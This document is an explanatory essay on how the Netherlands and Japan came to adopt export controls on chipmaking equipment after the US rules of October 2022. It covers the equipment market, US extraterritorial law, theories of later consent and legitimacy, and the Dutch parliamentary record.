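# Dutch and Japanese Accession to United States Semiconductor Export Controls on China

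## The October 2022 rules and the decisions of 2023

In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan each placed new export controls on advanced machines for making computer chips. The United States had restricted sales of such machines to China, along with advanced chips and parts for supercomputers, on 7 October 2022, before any ally had agreed to follow. The word "accession" describes the two allies' decisions only loosely, because the three governments signed no treaty and neither ally adopted the American text. The governments have never published the understanding they reached in Washington on 27 January 2023.

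Observers disagree about whether the Dutch and Japanese governments acted on their own judgment of the danger or gave in to American pressure. Their agreement may give some legitimacy to rules that the United States first made alone, but it may add very little if they were pressured into it. China, whose purchases the rules restrict, never agreed to them.

### How chips are made, and who makes the machines

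A chip begins as a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines build the circuit on it layer by layer, repeating much the same cycle dozens of times. A deposition machine lays down a thin film. Another machine coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to project the pattern onto the resist. An etching machine then removes the film wherever the developed resist leaves it bare. Inspection tools check for errors along the way. A factory that lacks any one of these machines cannot finish a chip, so a country that supplies only one of them can still hold up production.

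Lithography determines how fine the pattern on a chip can be. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and the immersion version puts water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and print far finer lines in one pass. A chipmaker without EUV can achieve part of this improvement by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion machine, but at a higher cost and with more defects.

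Very few firms build this equipment. ASML, of Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only maker of EUV machines, and its only rival in immersion DUV machines is Nikon of Japan. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99 percent of the 2019 market in the machines that project patterns onto wafers. Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote this reconstruction of the January understanding a few weeks after it was reached. Japan also leads in the tools that handle resist, a speciality of Tokyo Electron, which also makes deposition and etching machines.

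American firms, chiefly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are strongest in deposition, etching and process control. Nearly every Chinese chip factory depends on their equipment. CSIS estimated that China's lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was more than fifteen years behind the Dutch and Japanese in the chips its machines could print.

The Dutch government had blocked exports of EUV machines, one of these chokepoints, to China since 2019, but immersion DUV machines could still be sold there. The American Enterprise Institute, in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), counts the denial of EUV as a success of American and allied controls, but reports that Chinese chipmakers are still acquiring immersion machines and adapting them.

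### What the October 2022 rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, explained its reasons at length in the preamble to the rules. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes advanced chips and supercomputers as tools China was using for military planning, autonomous military systems, and calculations in the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. It also cites the surveillance of Chinese citizens with AI and China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The bureau also pointed to what Beijing calls military-civil fusion, the policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. It reasoned that if a seller cannot tell which chips will end up in weapons, a control that applies only to known military buyers will miss many of those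 chips.

That argument explains the shape of the rules. Instead of listing military customers and leaving everyone else alone, Washington drew a line through the technology itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release of 7 October, put the line in these places:

- for logic chips, which do the computing, at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation and anything below it, where the transistors stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat;
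- for DRAM, the short-term memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or less;
- for NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, at 128 layers or more.

The rules controlled equipment in two ways. They required a licence to sell any buyer in China one of eleven types of machine useful only for making chips more advanced than the rules' threshold. A much larger group of machines is used for both old and new chips, and whether these needed a licence depended on the factory buying them. For example, according to CSIS, the 14 nanometre plants of SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, lost access to both groups, while its 28 nanometre plants could still buy general-purpose machines.

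Officials could grant licences, but applications to supply Chinese-owned factories beyond the rules' technical thresholds faced a "presumption of denial", which CSIS calls a ban in practice. Officials reviewed applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or trusted countries. Shortly after 7 October, the Commerce Department gave Taiwanese and South Korean firms one-year authorisations to keep equipping their factories in China.

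The rules also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before shipping or servicing equipment for advanced Chinese factories, even if the equipment was wholly foreign and outside American jurisdiction. An American engineer working for a Dutch company could therefore need a licence to service the company's own machines at such a factory.

### Why Washington moved first, and why it could not stay alone

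The Commerce Department said in October 2022 that it had "briefed and consulted with close allies and partners", but no ally announced matching controls that day. Ana Swanson of the *New York Times* reported in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (2023) that well before the October rules came out, Washington was already pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments to limit their exports.

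CSIS gives two reasons why Washington did not wait for its allies. Chinese firms were buying equipment as fast as they could before controls arrived, so every month of negotiation let more machines through. Washington also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it had refused to bear itself. Both reasons are plausible, though the second is also the one an administration would want people to believe, and Allen and Benson write as admirers of the policy. Whatever the motive, moving first changed the question for the Dutch and Japanese from whether there should be a new control regime to whether they would join one.

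The usual multilateral route was unavailable in any case. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary forum in which states agree on lists of goods with military uses, works by consensus, and Russia is a member. Its existing entry for lithography covers machines with a light source shorter than 193 nanometres or a resolution, by a set formula, of 45 nanometres or finer. CSIS calculates that this covers EUV machines but not immersion DUV machines. Russia had made clear it would veto changes.

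Companies still objected to the United States acting alone. Many commenters on the equipment rules pointed out that Congress had stated a preference for multilateral controls, and they warned that foreign suppliers would undercut American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) replied that the matter was too urgent to wait, and that the controls anticipated formal adoption by Wassenaar. Adoption was unlikely, because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

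The commenters' most serious warning was about foreign suppliers. Officials call the problem backfilling, which happens when a customer who can no longer buy a product from one country's firms buys it from another's. In the simplest case, a Japanese firm sells an etching machine to a factory that used to buy American ones. CSIS describes a slower and worse version. In the categories that American firms dominated, Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly stopped trying to compete, because development would cost billions and win them only a small share of the market. Without American firms in China, a newcomer would have a large market free of its strongest rivals, and the profits could pay for product lines that later displaced American firms elsewhere.

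In that case the United States would have lost revenue, strengthened foreign competitors and barely slowed China. CSIS estimates that China would need decades to replace the American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. CSIS does not explain how it reached either figure, so both are best read as rough orders of magnitude. Still, it is hard to dispute that such help would make replacement much faster, and that the American controls could therefore work alone only for a short time.

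So Washington needed each ally to promise not to fill the gaps that American firms had left, and to restrict sales of machines that American firms did not make, above all immersion lithography machines. The allies worried about backfilling too. Benson told Swanson that the Dutch and Japanese feared foreign competitors would take their place in China if they withdrew. A common rule would ease that fear for all three countries, which gave the allies some commercial reason to join, apart from American pressure or security concerns. But van Gerven (2025), in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, reported that in June 2025 a senior Commerce official was still complaining to Congress about allies who backfilled.

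### How American law reaches a machine built abroad

The United States has two extraterritorial legal tools, which apply US law to goods that foreign companies such as ASML make and sell abroad. In October 2022, neither had much effect on ASML.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product bound for China or most other destinations falls under American control if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, according to the current version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. In a hypothetical €60 million scanner with €9 million of such parts, the share would be 15 percent, so American law would not apply and the Dutch government alone would decide whether to allow the export. ASML's machines do contain some American parts, including light sources from San Diego. In October 2022 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen,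 told investors that as a European company "with limited US technology in it" ASML would feel little direct effect, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022).

The threshold is set by regulation, so the bureau can change it. In October 2023 it set the threshold at zero for certain lithography machines bound for advanced logic production in China. Under that clause, the €9 million of parts in the example would be enough to subject the machine to the American rules, as would a single controlled component. ASML said in its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that it expected the new American rules to affect only a limited number of Chinese factories.

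The zero-share clause does not apply if the country the machine comes from has put that machine on its own control list. An ally can therefore take the licensing decision back from the United States by adopting the control itself. According to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, Japan listed the equipment for all destinations on 23 July 2023 and the Netherlands did so on 9 September 2024. The first Dutch order, in 2023, had covered only the newer immersion models.

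The foreign direct product rule instead depends on the tools and know-how used to make a product. A foreign good with no American parts can still fall under American control if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The October 2022 rules applied this test to advanced chips, goods going into Chinese supercomputers, and sales to 28 named Chinese organisations. They could therefore bind a Taiwanese chip factory equipped with American machines. But according to Swanson, the new measures "applied only to chips, not the machinery used to make them". ASML (2022) likewise told investors on 19 October that the measures did not change the rules for lithography equipment it shipped from the Netherlands.

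Washington extended the device to machinery two years later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The reasoning runs through a chain of products, and an etching machine built in Japan shows how:

1. The machine contains chips, as all such machines do, to run its motors and sensors.
2. A factory somewhere, perhaps in Taiwan, made those chips. The bureau presumes that any chip factory in the world uses at least one tool derived from American technology.
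3. The chip therefore counts as a product of American technology, and a listed type of machine that contains it comes under American control.
4. If the seller knows that the machine is going to China, the sale needs an American licence, unless an exemption applies.

The presumption in step 2 covers almost all modern machines, since hardly any lack a chip. The remaining limits are the list of machine types, the destination and the exemptions. The rule exempts exports from a list of allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, and from any other country with equivalent controls.

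The order of events bears on the claim that American law compelled the allies. When the Dutch and Japanese negotiators came to Washington in January 2023, their immersion machines were largely outside American jurisdiction, and the United States had not yet used the foreign direct product rule or the de minimis rule against them. It plainly could, since the first rule already applied to chips and the de minimis share needed only an amendment. Any pressure from American law came from the possibility that Washington would extend these rules to the machines.

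### From October 2022 to September 2023

Public knowledge of the January understanding comes from unnamed sources. Swanson relied on people familiar with the agreement, one of whom said it included at least some limits on DUV machines. The Associated Press report *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) relied on a single source. CSIS's sources confirmed that the terms covered both advanced lithography and backfilling, and some officials preferred the word "understanding" to "deal" because details remained open. The accounts agree, but they may all come from the same few officials. Allen and Benson attribute the secrecy to fear of Chinese retaliation. They add that some of the Dutch measures might never become public, such as an instruction to licensing officers to refuse applications they used to consider case by case.

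The main dates are these.

- 7 October 2022: The United States releases its rules. The equipment controls take effect the same day, the limits on American persons on 12 October, and the chip and supercomputer controls on 21 October.
- December 2022: The Commerce Department puts Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment on its list of restricted companies.
- January 2023: President Biden meets the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, separately and urges tighter controls on both.
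- 27 January 2023: Dutch and Japanese officials hold talks in Washington with Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the three sides reach their understanding. None of them announces or publishes it.
- 28 January 2023: ASML (2023) tells investors that governments must still work out the measures in detail and put them into legislation.
- 8 March 2023: The Dutch trade minister informs parliament that new controls are coming.
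- 23 May 2023: Japan issues its order.
- 30 June 2023: The Netherlands publishes its order.
- 23 July 2023: The Japanese order takes effect.
- 1 September 2023: The Dutch order takes effect, almost eleven months after the American rules.

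## What agreement after the fact can justify

The Dutch and Japanese governments' agreement in 2023 could not have authorised the American decision of October 2022 in advance. It might still settle a grievance they had about that decision, give the controls a standing from 2023 onwards that they had lacked, or suggest that Washington had been right. Philosophers and lawyers have studied all three possibilities, though usually with patients, children or citizens in mind, and they set different conditions for each.

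### Prior, subsequent and hypothetical consent

Consent ordinarily comes before the act. A patient signs a form, and an operation that would otherwise be an assault becomes permissible. Subsequent consent comes afterwards, as when a patient wakes to find that a surgeon has removed her appendix while she was unconscious, and she accepts it. Hypothetical consent is never given, and someone argues only that the patient would have agreed if the surgeon had been able to ask.

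In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin suggested that a child's later consent could help to excuse a parent's earlier imposition. He described a parent's restriction as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" of its wisdom, a passage that *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) takes as a starting point. Dworkin meant this as a limit on parental power, since parents lose the wager if they impose something the child will never come to see as correct. The comparison with allies is awkward, because neither the Netherlands nor Japan needed Washington to decide what was good for it. But the two cases share a difficulty, because parents bring up the child who will later judge them, and a powerful state can influence the governments whose later agreement it will cite.

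Most philosophers who considered retroactive consent rejected it. They argued that a person holds a right until she gives it up, so later consent cannot change whether an earlier act was permissible. Chwang replies that they have mistaken consent for gratitude. On his account, to consent to something is not to mind it, in the practical sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and a person can do that as easily after the event as before. In his example, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. The owner can be glad of the result and still demand payment for the ruined bag. Similarly, if a Dutch minister was glad to see China lose access to certain machines, that would not mean the minister had accepted how Washington went about it.

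Chwang generally answers objections to later consent by arguing that they apply to prior consent as well. Faulty memory can distort later consent, but people who consent in advance can also misjudge the future. Brainwashing can produce either kind of consent, and it invalidates both because it bypasses the person's own reasoning. He leaves open exactly which causes of consent are acceptable, the question that matters most in the Dutch and Japanese case.

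A harder case for Chwang is a seducer who overrides a woman's refusal because he expects her to consent afterwards. Chwang grants for the sake of argument that the man acts wrongly, and attributes this to the special weight of refusal in sexual matters. On this explanation, a refusal at the time can outweigh later consent, but Chwang gives no general rule for when else it does. It would therefore matter for the export controls whether the allies had refused before October 2022 or had merely not yet agreed.

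Anyone who acts expecting later consent risks never getting it. Chwang proposes choosing one standard and keeping to it, judging the act either by whether consent came or by whether the actor had good reason to expect it. Under the first standard, the American decision was risky, but the allies' agreement in 2023 could justify it. Under the second, its justification depends on what Washington had learned from consulting them by October 2022.

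Hypothetical consent is a weaker justification. Ronald Dworkin attacked it in *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on John Rawls, whose theory of justice rests on the principles people would choose if they did not know their own talents or tastes. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other, who is about to win, refuses. It may be true that the second player would have agreed before the game to a rule to abandon such hands. But that shows only that the rule is fair and sensible, and the argument for applying it rests entirely on its fairness.

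Two of Ronald Dworkin's other examples bear more directly on allies. In the first, an owner who did not know on Monday what a painting was worth would have sold it for $100. That gives nobody the right to take it for $100 on Wednesday, once the owner has learned its value. In the second, a keen card player might have accepted a rule only because another player insisted on it and he did not want to miss the game. Dworkin argues that if the player had actually accepted the rule, he could not complain of duress, but since he never did, the fact that he would have accepted it does not bind him. So it would not help Washington to argue that the Dutch would have agreed in September 2022 if American officials had pushed hard enough.

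Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, replies that the objection has little force where actual consent was never relevant. The rule against harming others binds people whether or not they agree to it, so a philosopher may still use an imaginary agreement to show that such a rule is justified. Her reply leaves room for the claim that any reasonable government, deciding without threats, would accept limits on selling the means to design nuclear weapons, but it gives much less support to the claim that a company in Veldhoven must obey the US Commerce Department.

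### Justification and legitimacy

A rule can be good even if the government that issued it had no right to impose it on everyone it covers. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, A. John Simmons (1999) bases an account of the state on this distinction. Justifying a state means answering objections to it by showing that it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. A state's legitimacy is its exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to coerce them if they do not. Simmons follows John Locke in holding that only actual dealings between state and subject, above all the subject's free and informed consent, can create that right.

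Simmons compares the state to a business. A firm may be efficient, generous and useful to its customers, but it still may not bill someone who never hired it. It can also have rights over some people and not others, so legitimacy has to be judged separately for each party. Simmons is writing about citizens, and Washington does not claim to govern the Netherlands. But its extraterritorial rules impose duties on foreign companies, which raises a narrower form of his question. Even if its policy is wise, the Commerce Department could have the right to direct Applied Materials, an American company, but not ASML, a Dutch one.

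Simmons's main opponents follow Immanuel Kant, who argued that people can enjoy their rights only under a state and that everyone therefore has a duty to join one. A defender of the October 2022 rules could similarly argue that no country is safe unless somebody controls chipmaking equipment, and that only the United States was in a position to start. Simmons objects that Kant's argument may establish a duty to live under some state, but it does not explain why a person must obey the particular state that claims her. Likewise, even if every country needs controls on chipmaking equipment, it does not follow that every country must accept the American ones.

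For Simmons's Lockean, Washington's need for its allies weakened its claim on them. On this view, if an arrangement would collapse without unwilling participants, that is an argument against its having any right to coerce them.

He adds two qualifications. A state or business may resist active efforts to undermine it, and a person may not be free to stay out of an arrangement that is essential to other people's well-being if it cannot succeed without her. A Dutch company that keeps selling a machine it has always sold is only staying out. A Japanese company that develops a new etching tool to win the customers Lam Research had to abandon comes closer to undermining the controls, although this is also ordinary competition. Since only ASML and Nikon make immersion machines, their governments' participation was necessary. If the controls are as important to other people's safety as Washington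 believes, the two governments may even have had a duty to adopt some, but the United States would still not have had the right to adopt them on their behalf.

### What later agreement can do

At a minimum, an ally that agrees late can waive its own complaint, and that waiver concerns only the ally itself. The Netherlands might have objected that Washington presented it with a finished policy, or that American law now restricted which customers American engineers at Dutch companies could serve. It could waive either objection, provided that it knew what it was giving up and could have kept objecting without being punished.

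Agreement can also authorise a rule from the day of the agreement onwards, but neither ally adopted the American text. The Dutch order binds ASML because the Dutch government already had authority over exports from Veldhoven. That order can be legitimate without making an American rule on the same machine legitimate. To authorise the American rule, the Dutch would have had to accept that Washington has the right to regulate ASML's sales, and a government might adopt its own control precisely to avoid accepting that.

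Authorisation requires a real option to refuse. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) discuss how free that choice must be for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). By legitimacy they mean a right to rule, which gives those under the rules a reason to comply even with rules they dislike. They deny that the consent of states is enough to create it. Many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to confer. Even a democracy's consent is insufficient if refusing would seriously harm it. Staying out of the WTO would be so harmful to a weak democracy that its membership lacks the "substantial" voluntariness that consent needs to confer legitimacy. They point to research on the trade talks of 1986 to 1994, in which poor countries had such unattractive alternatives that their consent was merely nominal.

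The argument applies with less force to the Netherlands and Japan because they are rich countries. But it depends on how much a country would lose by refusing, and a rich country can lose a lot if its largest technology company relies on American parts. Buchanan and Keohane still give consent weight. They presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights. By that standard, an understanding reached in January 2023 would not by itself establish consent in 2026.

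Lefkowitz (2016) takes a more permissive view in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, arguing that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if nobody agreed to them in free and fair conditions. On this view, the legitimacy of the controls would depend more on their effects and less on the quality of the allies' consent. Simmons would probably answer that good effects help to justify an institution but don't establish whom it may command.

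If two governments with their own intelligence services, engineers and commercial interests study a policy and then adopt it, their agreement may also be evidence that the policy was sound. This is the only way the events of 2023 could vindicate the original decision, because good reasons for the controls in 2023 may well have applied in October 2022.

However, Dutch and Japanese agreement supports the American judgment only if the two governments had reasons other than American threats and had their own information about the danger. A ministry that adopts a control to avoid a worse American one shows that it takes the American threat seriously, but its decision is not evidence about Chinese weapons programmes. If Dutch officials took their view of the danger from an American briefing, their agreement largely repeats the American judgment.

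An agreement made under pressure can therefore be binding without being evidence that its terms are good. If Ronald Dworkin's card player had given in to the other player's insistence, he would have been bound by the rule, but his agreement would not have shown that the rule was a good one.

### Consent and pressure in international law

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that codifies international law, distinguished earlier from later consent in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under article 20, a state that validly consents to another state's act cannot treat it as a wrong against itself, provided the act stays within the limits of the consent. For example, permission for foreign airliners to cross a state's territory does not cover troop transports. This consent must come before or during the act. Later consent falls under article 45, which deals with losing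 the right to bring a claim. Because later consent only ends the injured state's right to complain, the law avoids the philosophers' puzzle about how consent on Tuesday could change an act done on Monday.

According to the commission's commentary, consent must be free, clearly established and actually expressed by the state. Nobody may presume consent just because the state would have agreed if asked, a rule consistent with Ronald Dworkin's view. Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate consent. A state may also waive a claim by its conduct, but only if that conduct is unequivocal. When Nauru sued Australia over the restoration of land exhausted by phosphate mining, Australia argued that Nauruan leaders had waived the claim around the time of independence, through an agreement about the industry and through public statements. The International Court of Justice found no clear and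 unequivocal waiver in either.

By that standard, the Dutch and Japanese orders of 2023 would be poor evidence of a waiver, since a government can restrict its own exports while denying that the United States has the right to restrict them. A waiver under the articles also requires a breach. If the October 2022 rules broke no obligation to the Netherlands or Japan, neither country had a legal claim to waive, even if it had political grievances.

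Treaty law defines duress narrowly. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the United Nations Charter. Disputes about the article usually concern military pressure. *Bombs for Bargains* (Najandimanesh 2026), for example, considers whether a treaty imposed on Iran by such pressure could be valid. Lawyers do not generally read the article to cover economic pressure. A declaration accompanying the convention condemns political and economic coercion, but it is not binding, as Just Security notes in an analysis of a minerals agreement between the United States and Ukraine. Some scholars argue for a wider reading because, in their view, the narrow one favours strong states. The Dutch, Japanese and American governments signed no treaty, so article 52 could apply to their understanding only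 by analogy.

The commission comes closer to addressing economic coercion in article 18, which makes a state responsible if it coerces another into committing a wrongful act against a third. Serious economic pressure can qualify, but only if it leaves the coerced state no effective choice; making refusal more expensive is not enough.

One of the cases the commission cites closely resembles the argument over the chip controls, except that the United States was the one alleging compulsion. During the First World War, Romania destroyed an American company's oil installations. The American government later held Britain responsible, alleging that it had "compelled a weaker Ally to acquiesce" for a purpose that was primarily Britain's. Britain answered that its influence had stayed within the limits of "persuasion and good counsel" between governments in a common cause. Neither side disputed that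 a state is responsible for what it compels another to do, but they disagreed about whether Britain had compelled Romania.

### A worked example of what joining reveals

The following hypothetical example uses invented numbers to show how much an outsider could learn from knowing only that an ally joined.

Suppose an ally must decide whether to adopt equipment controls. If it joins, China gets fewer machines, which gives the ally a security benefit *b*, but the ally's firms lose sales worth *c*. If it refuses, there is a probability *p* that Washington will extend American law to the ally's machines and block the sales anyway. The ally then gets the same security benefit and loses the same sales, but it also loses control over licensing, which it values at *d*. If Washington does nothing, nothing changes for the ally and its payoff is zero.

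Joining is therefore worth *b* − *c*, and refusing is worth *p*(*b* − *c* − *d*) on average. The ally does better by joining if the difference between them is positive:

(1 − *p*)(*b* − *c*) + *pd* > 0

The term with *b* and *c* represents the ally's own assessment of the controls. It shrinks as *p* rises, because the ally's decision has less effect on whether the sales go ahead. The remaining term, *pd*, is the value of keeping the licensing office at home.

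Now let *b* = 6, *c* = 10 and *d* = 3. This government thinks the controls cost four units more than they are worth, and would refuse if it had nothing to fear from Washington. The condition becomes −4(1 − *p*) + 3*p* > 0, or 7*p* > 4. So the government joins once *p* exceeds 4/7, about 57 percent, even though its view of the controls hasn't changed. A government with the same *c* and *d* that puts the security benefit at 12 thinks the controls are worth having, and joins whatever Washington does. The table gives the advantage of joining over refusing for both governments.

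| Probability that Washington blocks the sales anyway | Unconvinced government (*b* = 6) | Convinced government (*b* = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| 0.9 | +2.3 | +2.9 |

At a probability of 0.5, only the convinced government joins, so an observer can tell it from the unconvinced one. At 0.6 both join, so an observer who thought the ally equally likely to be convinced or unconvinced should still think so after seeing it join.

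More generally, joining shows only that the ally's net loss from the controls, *c* − *b*, is less than *pd*/(1 − *p*). If the lost sales are 10, this limit is informative at a probability of 0.5, where it is 3, but useless at 0.9, where it is 27.

Chwang gives a more everyday version, in which two friends are choosing a restaurant. One of them would most like to insist on his favourite and get it. His second choice is to give in, and his last is to insist and end up eating alone. He gives in. His consent is genuine, but it does not show that he prefers the other restaurant. For the unconvinced government, the three corresponding outcomes are worth 0, −4 and −7.

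The relevant probability is the ally's own estimate, so the model can apply even if Washington makes no threat. Washington only has to be able to extend its rules, as it was in January 2023, and the ally has to expect that it will.

The model leaves out Chinese retaliation, the fear that competitors would pick up abandoned customers, and the wish to stay on good terms with a military protector. Including these factors would change the numbers but would not make joining stronger evidence of conviction.

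Evidence about an ally's motives has to come from situations in which a convinced government and an unconvinced one would behave differently. Adopting a control with little reason to expect American action, or going further than Washington asked, suggests that the ally was convinced. If the American threat recedes, a convinced government will go on refusing licences, while an unconvinced one has reason to start granting them again. An ally's refusal to adopt controls is also informative, especially when the risk of American action is high, because the ally must then think the controls would badly damage its interests. Official explanations are harder to use as evidence, because a government that joined only to keep control of its own licensing has every reason to describe the decision as its own.

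## The reasons the two governments gave

Dutch and Japanese ministers presented their controls as security measures that their governments had decided on for themselves, though both acknowledged that talks with the United States had played some part. The Dutch record is much fuller because members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, questioned the government throughout the negotiations. Liesje Schreinemacher, the minister for foreign trade and development cooperation, gave most of the answers.

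### What the Dutch minister said before the January understanding

Laurens Dassen, of the pro-European party Volt, submitted written questions on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the American rules appeared. He asked whether American officials had requested a matching Dutch policy, and whether Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, had asked Schreinemacher on 1 June to ban exports of DUV machines. In her answers of 8 November, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2022), she confirmed regular talks with the United States about exports of advanced technology, but would not discuss the meeting with Graves because it was confidential. She also said, in reply to another of Dassen's questions, that she allowed for the possibility that the proposed ban had economic motives.

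Ten days later she spoke more freely to the newspaper NRC, in an interview that WorldECR's *Dutch will restrict China chip exports 'on their own terms'* (2022) quotes at length. She said the Netherlands would "not copy the American measures one-to-one" and that Washington could not simply impose changes on it. She added that the Americans needed the Dutch too, and that a country with such important companies should not give away its negotiating room easily. The two governments had been talking intensively for two years and might reach a deal within months. According to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can't blindly follow US diktat*, Dutch officials had never before set out their position in public.

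The minister was still bargaining and had reason to sound hard to persuade, so the interview is weak evidence of how far the Dutch shared the American view of China. But she also said that the Netherlands wanted to tighten its controls, which she did not need to concede if she only wanted to hold out.

Parliament took up the interview the following week, in the Tweede Kamer's question hour (*Vragenuur*) of 22 November. Marieke Koekkoek of Volt asked whether it was wise for the Netherlands to take a first step towards the United States. Schreinemacher rejected that description, saying that any restriction would be a new Dutch judgment about Dutch national security, based on three aims: preventing undesirable uses of Dutch goods, avoiding strategic dependence on other countries, and keeping the country's technological lead. She also defended Dutch economic interests, warning that if the EU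 negotiated for everyone, it might give DUV technology away to the Americans.

The sharpest criticism came a day later in committee, from Tom van der Lee of the green party GroenLinks. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), he argued that a government serious about making its own assessment could have done so long before, instead of waiting for America to act. He said ASML was close to a monopolist and did not depend on China to survive. He asked repeatedly for the date by which the government would decide. Schreinemacher replied that she had no such date, because the negotiations had no end date by which she had to fix her position. At least in that reply, she did not separate the government's own assessment from its negotiating position.

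Schreinemacher told the committee that the MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, gave more reasons every year to worry about "certain countries", and that the American measures were another factor. She called national security the highest interest in trade policy and added that the Netherlands already had a restrictive export policy towards China and was shifting further. The Tweede Kamer's *Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel en Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* records a motion van der Lee proposed that evening, which required the outcome by 1 February. Schreinemacher advised members to vote against it, saying that the question was complex and the situation still changing.

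Her follow-up letter of 1 December, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022), came with a confidential annex. In the public part she formally set out the three aims, with national security as their starting point, and disclosed that the cabinet had adopted them on 18 December 2020. Officials weigh each licence application against the aims, and how they do so may change over time. She wrote that the government was mainly trying to clear up uncertainty for Dutch companies about the American rules, and was also talking to Washington about unintended effects on competition. She did not say whether the Dutch shared the assessment of Chinese military technology on which Washington had based the rules.

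On 12 December the business newspaper Financieele Dagblad reported an agreement to restrict exports of chip technology to China. Schreinemacher and the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, answered questions about it eight days later, in another of the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2022). They wrote that no change of policy was at issue "at this moment" and that they could not discuss talks with partner countries. Their answer may have been literally true, but it gave parliament little warning of the understanding the three governments reached 38 days later.

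In mid-January, two days before Rutte was due to see Biden, Schreinemacher moved further towards the American position on the television programme Buitenhof. The South China Morning Post's *Netherlands won't summarily agree to US export restrictions on China* reports that she said the Americans had "justified worries" about relying on Asia for advanced chips, and about chips being used militarily or against the Netherlands. She still would not accept the American rules wholesale, but said they had changed the playing field.

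### The letter of March 2023 and the June order

Schreinemacher announced the new controls on 8 March 2023, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). She first gave the government's own analysis, which was that advances in chipmaking technology keep changing the security effect of exporting machines, including machines not yet under export control. The cabinet had therefore concluded that it needed further measures. She mentioned talks with international partners only after this, saying they had "also" shown that some specific national controls were necessary.

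The letter covers the most advanced immersion DUV machines and certain deposition tools, and explains why the government would not wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia could block a proposal. The words "China" and "United States" do not appear in it. The third of the policy's three aims had also changed slightly since December, when it was to preserve Dutch technological leadership "and Western standards". The March version omits the last three words. Schreinemacher did not explain the change, but a policy presented as having no target country is easier to defend without the reference to Western standards.

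Derk Jan Eppink, of the right-wing party JA21, asked why she had not named China. She replied on 11 April, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2023), that Dutch export control policy is country-neutral, although officials consider the country of destination when they assess an application. Five months earlier she had told the committee that the Netherlands had a restrictive policy towards China. The two statements are compatible if the rules are written neutrally but officials apply them restrictively to China.

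Ten days after that reply, Schreinemacher had to respond to a warning from the Chinese ambassador, Tan Jian. In *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, Schreinemacher (2023) reminded parliament that trade between the Netherlands and China had reached €73 billion in 2021 and that Dutch companies would continue to earn a good deal in the Chinese market. She added that the government would keep explaining its reasons to Beijing.

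"We've taken this step on national security grounds," Schreinemacher said when the order appeared on 30 June. The Dutch government's announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), describes the measure as country-neutral and aimed at "the most important vulnerabilities". *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, includes an explanatory note. According to the note, advanced chips can help in developing high-grade weapon systems and weapons of mass destruction, so the government needs to check beforehand who will use the equipment and for what. The note adds that uncontrolled exports could have "other, significant implications" for the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies, without naming any.

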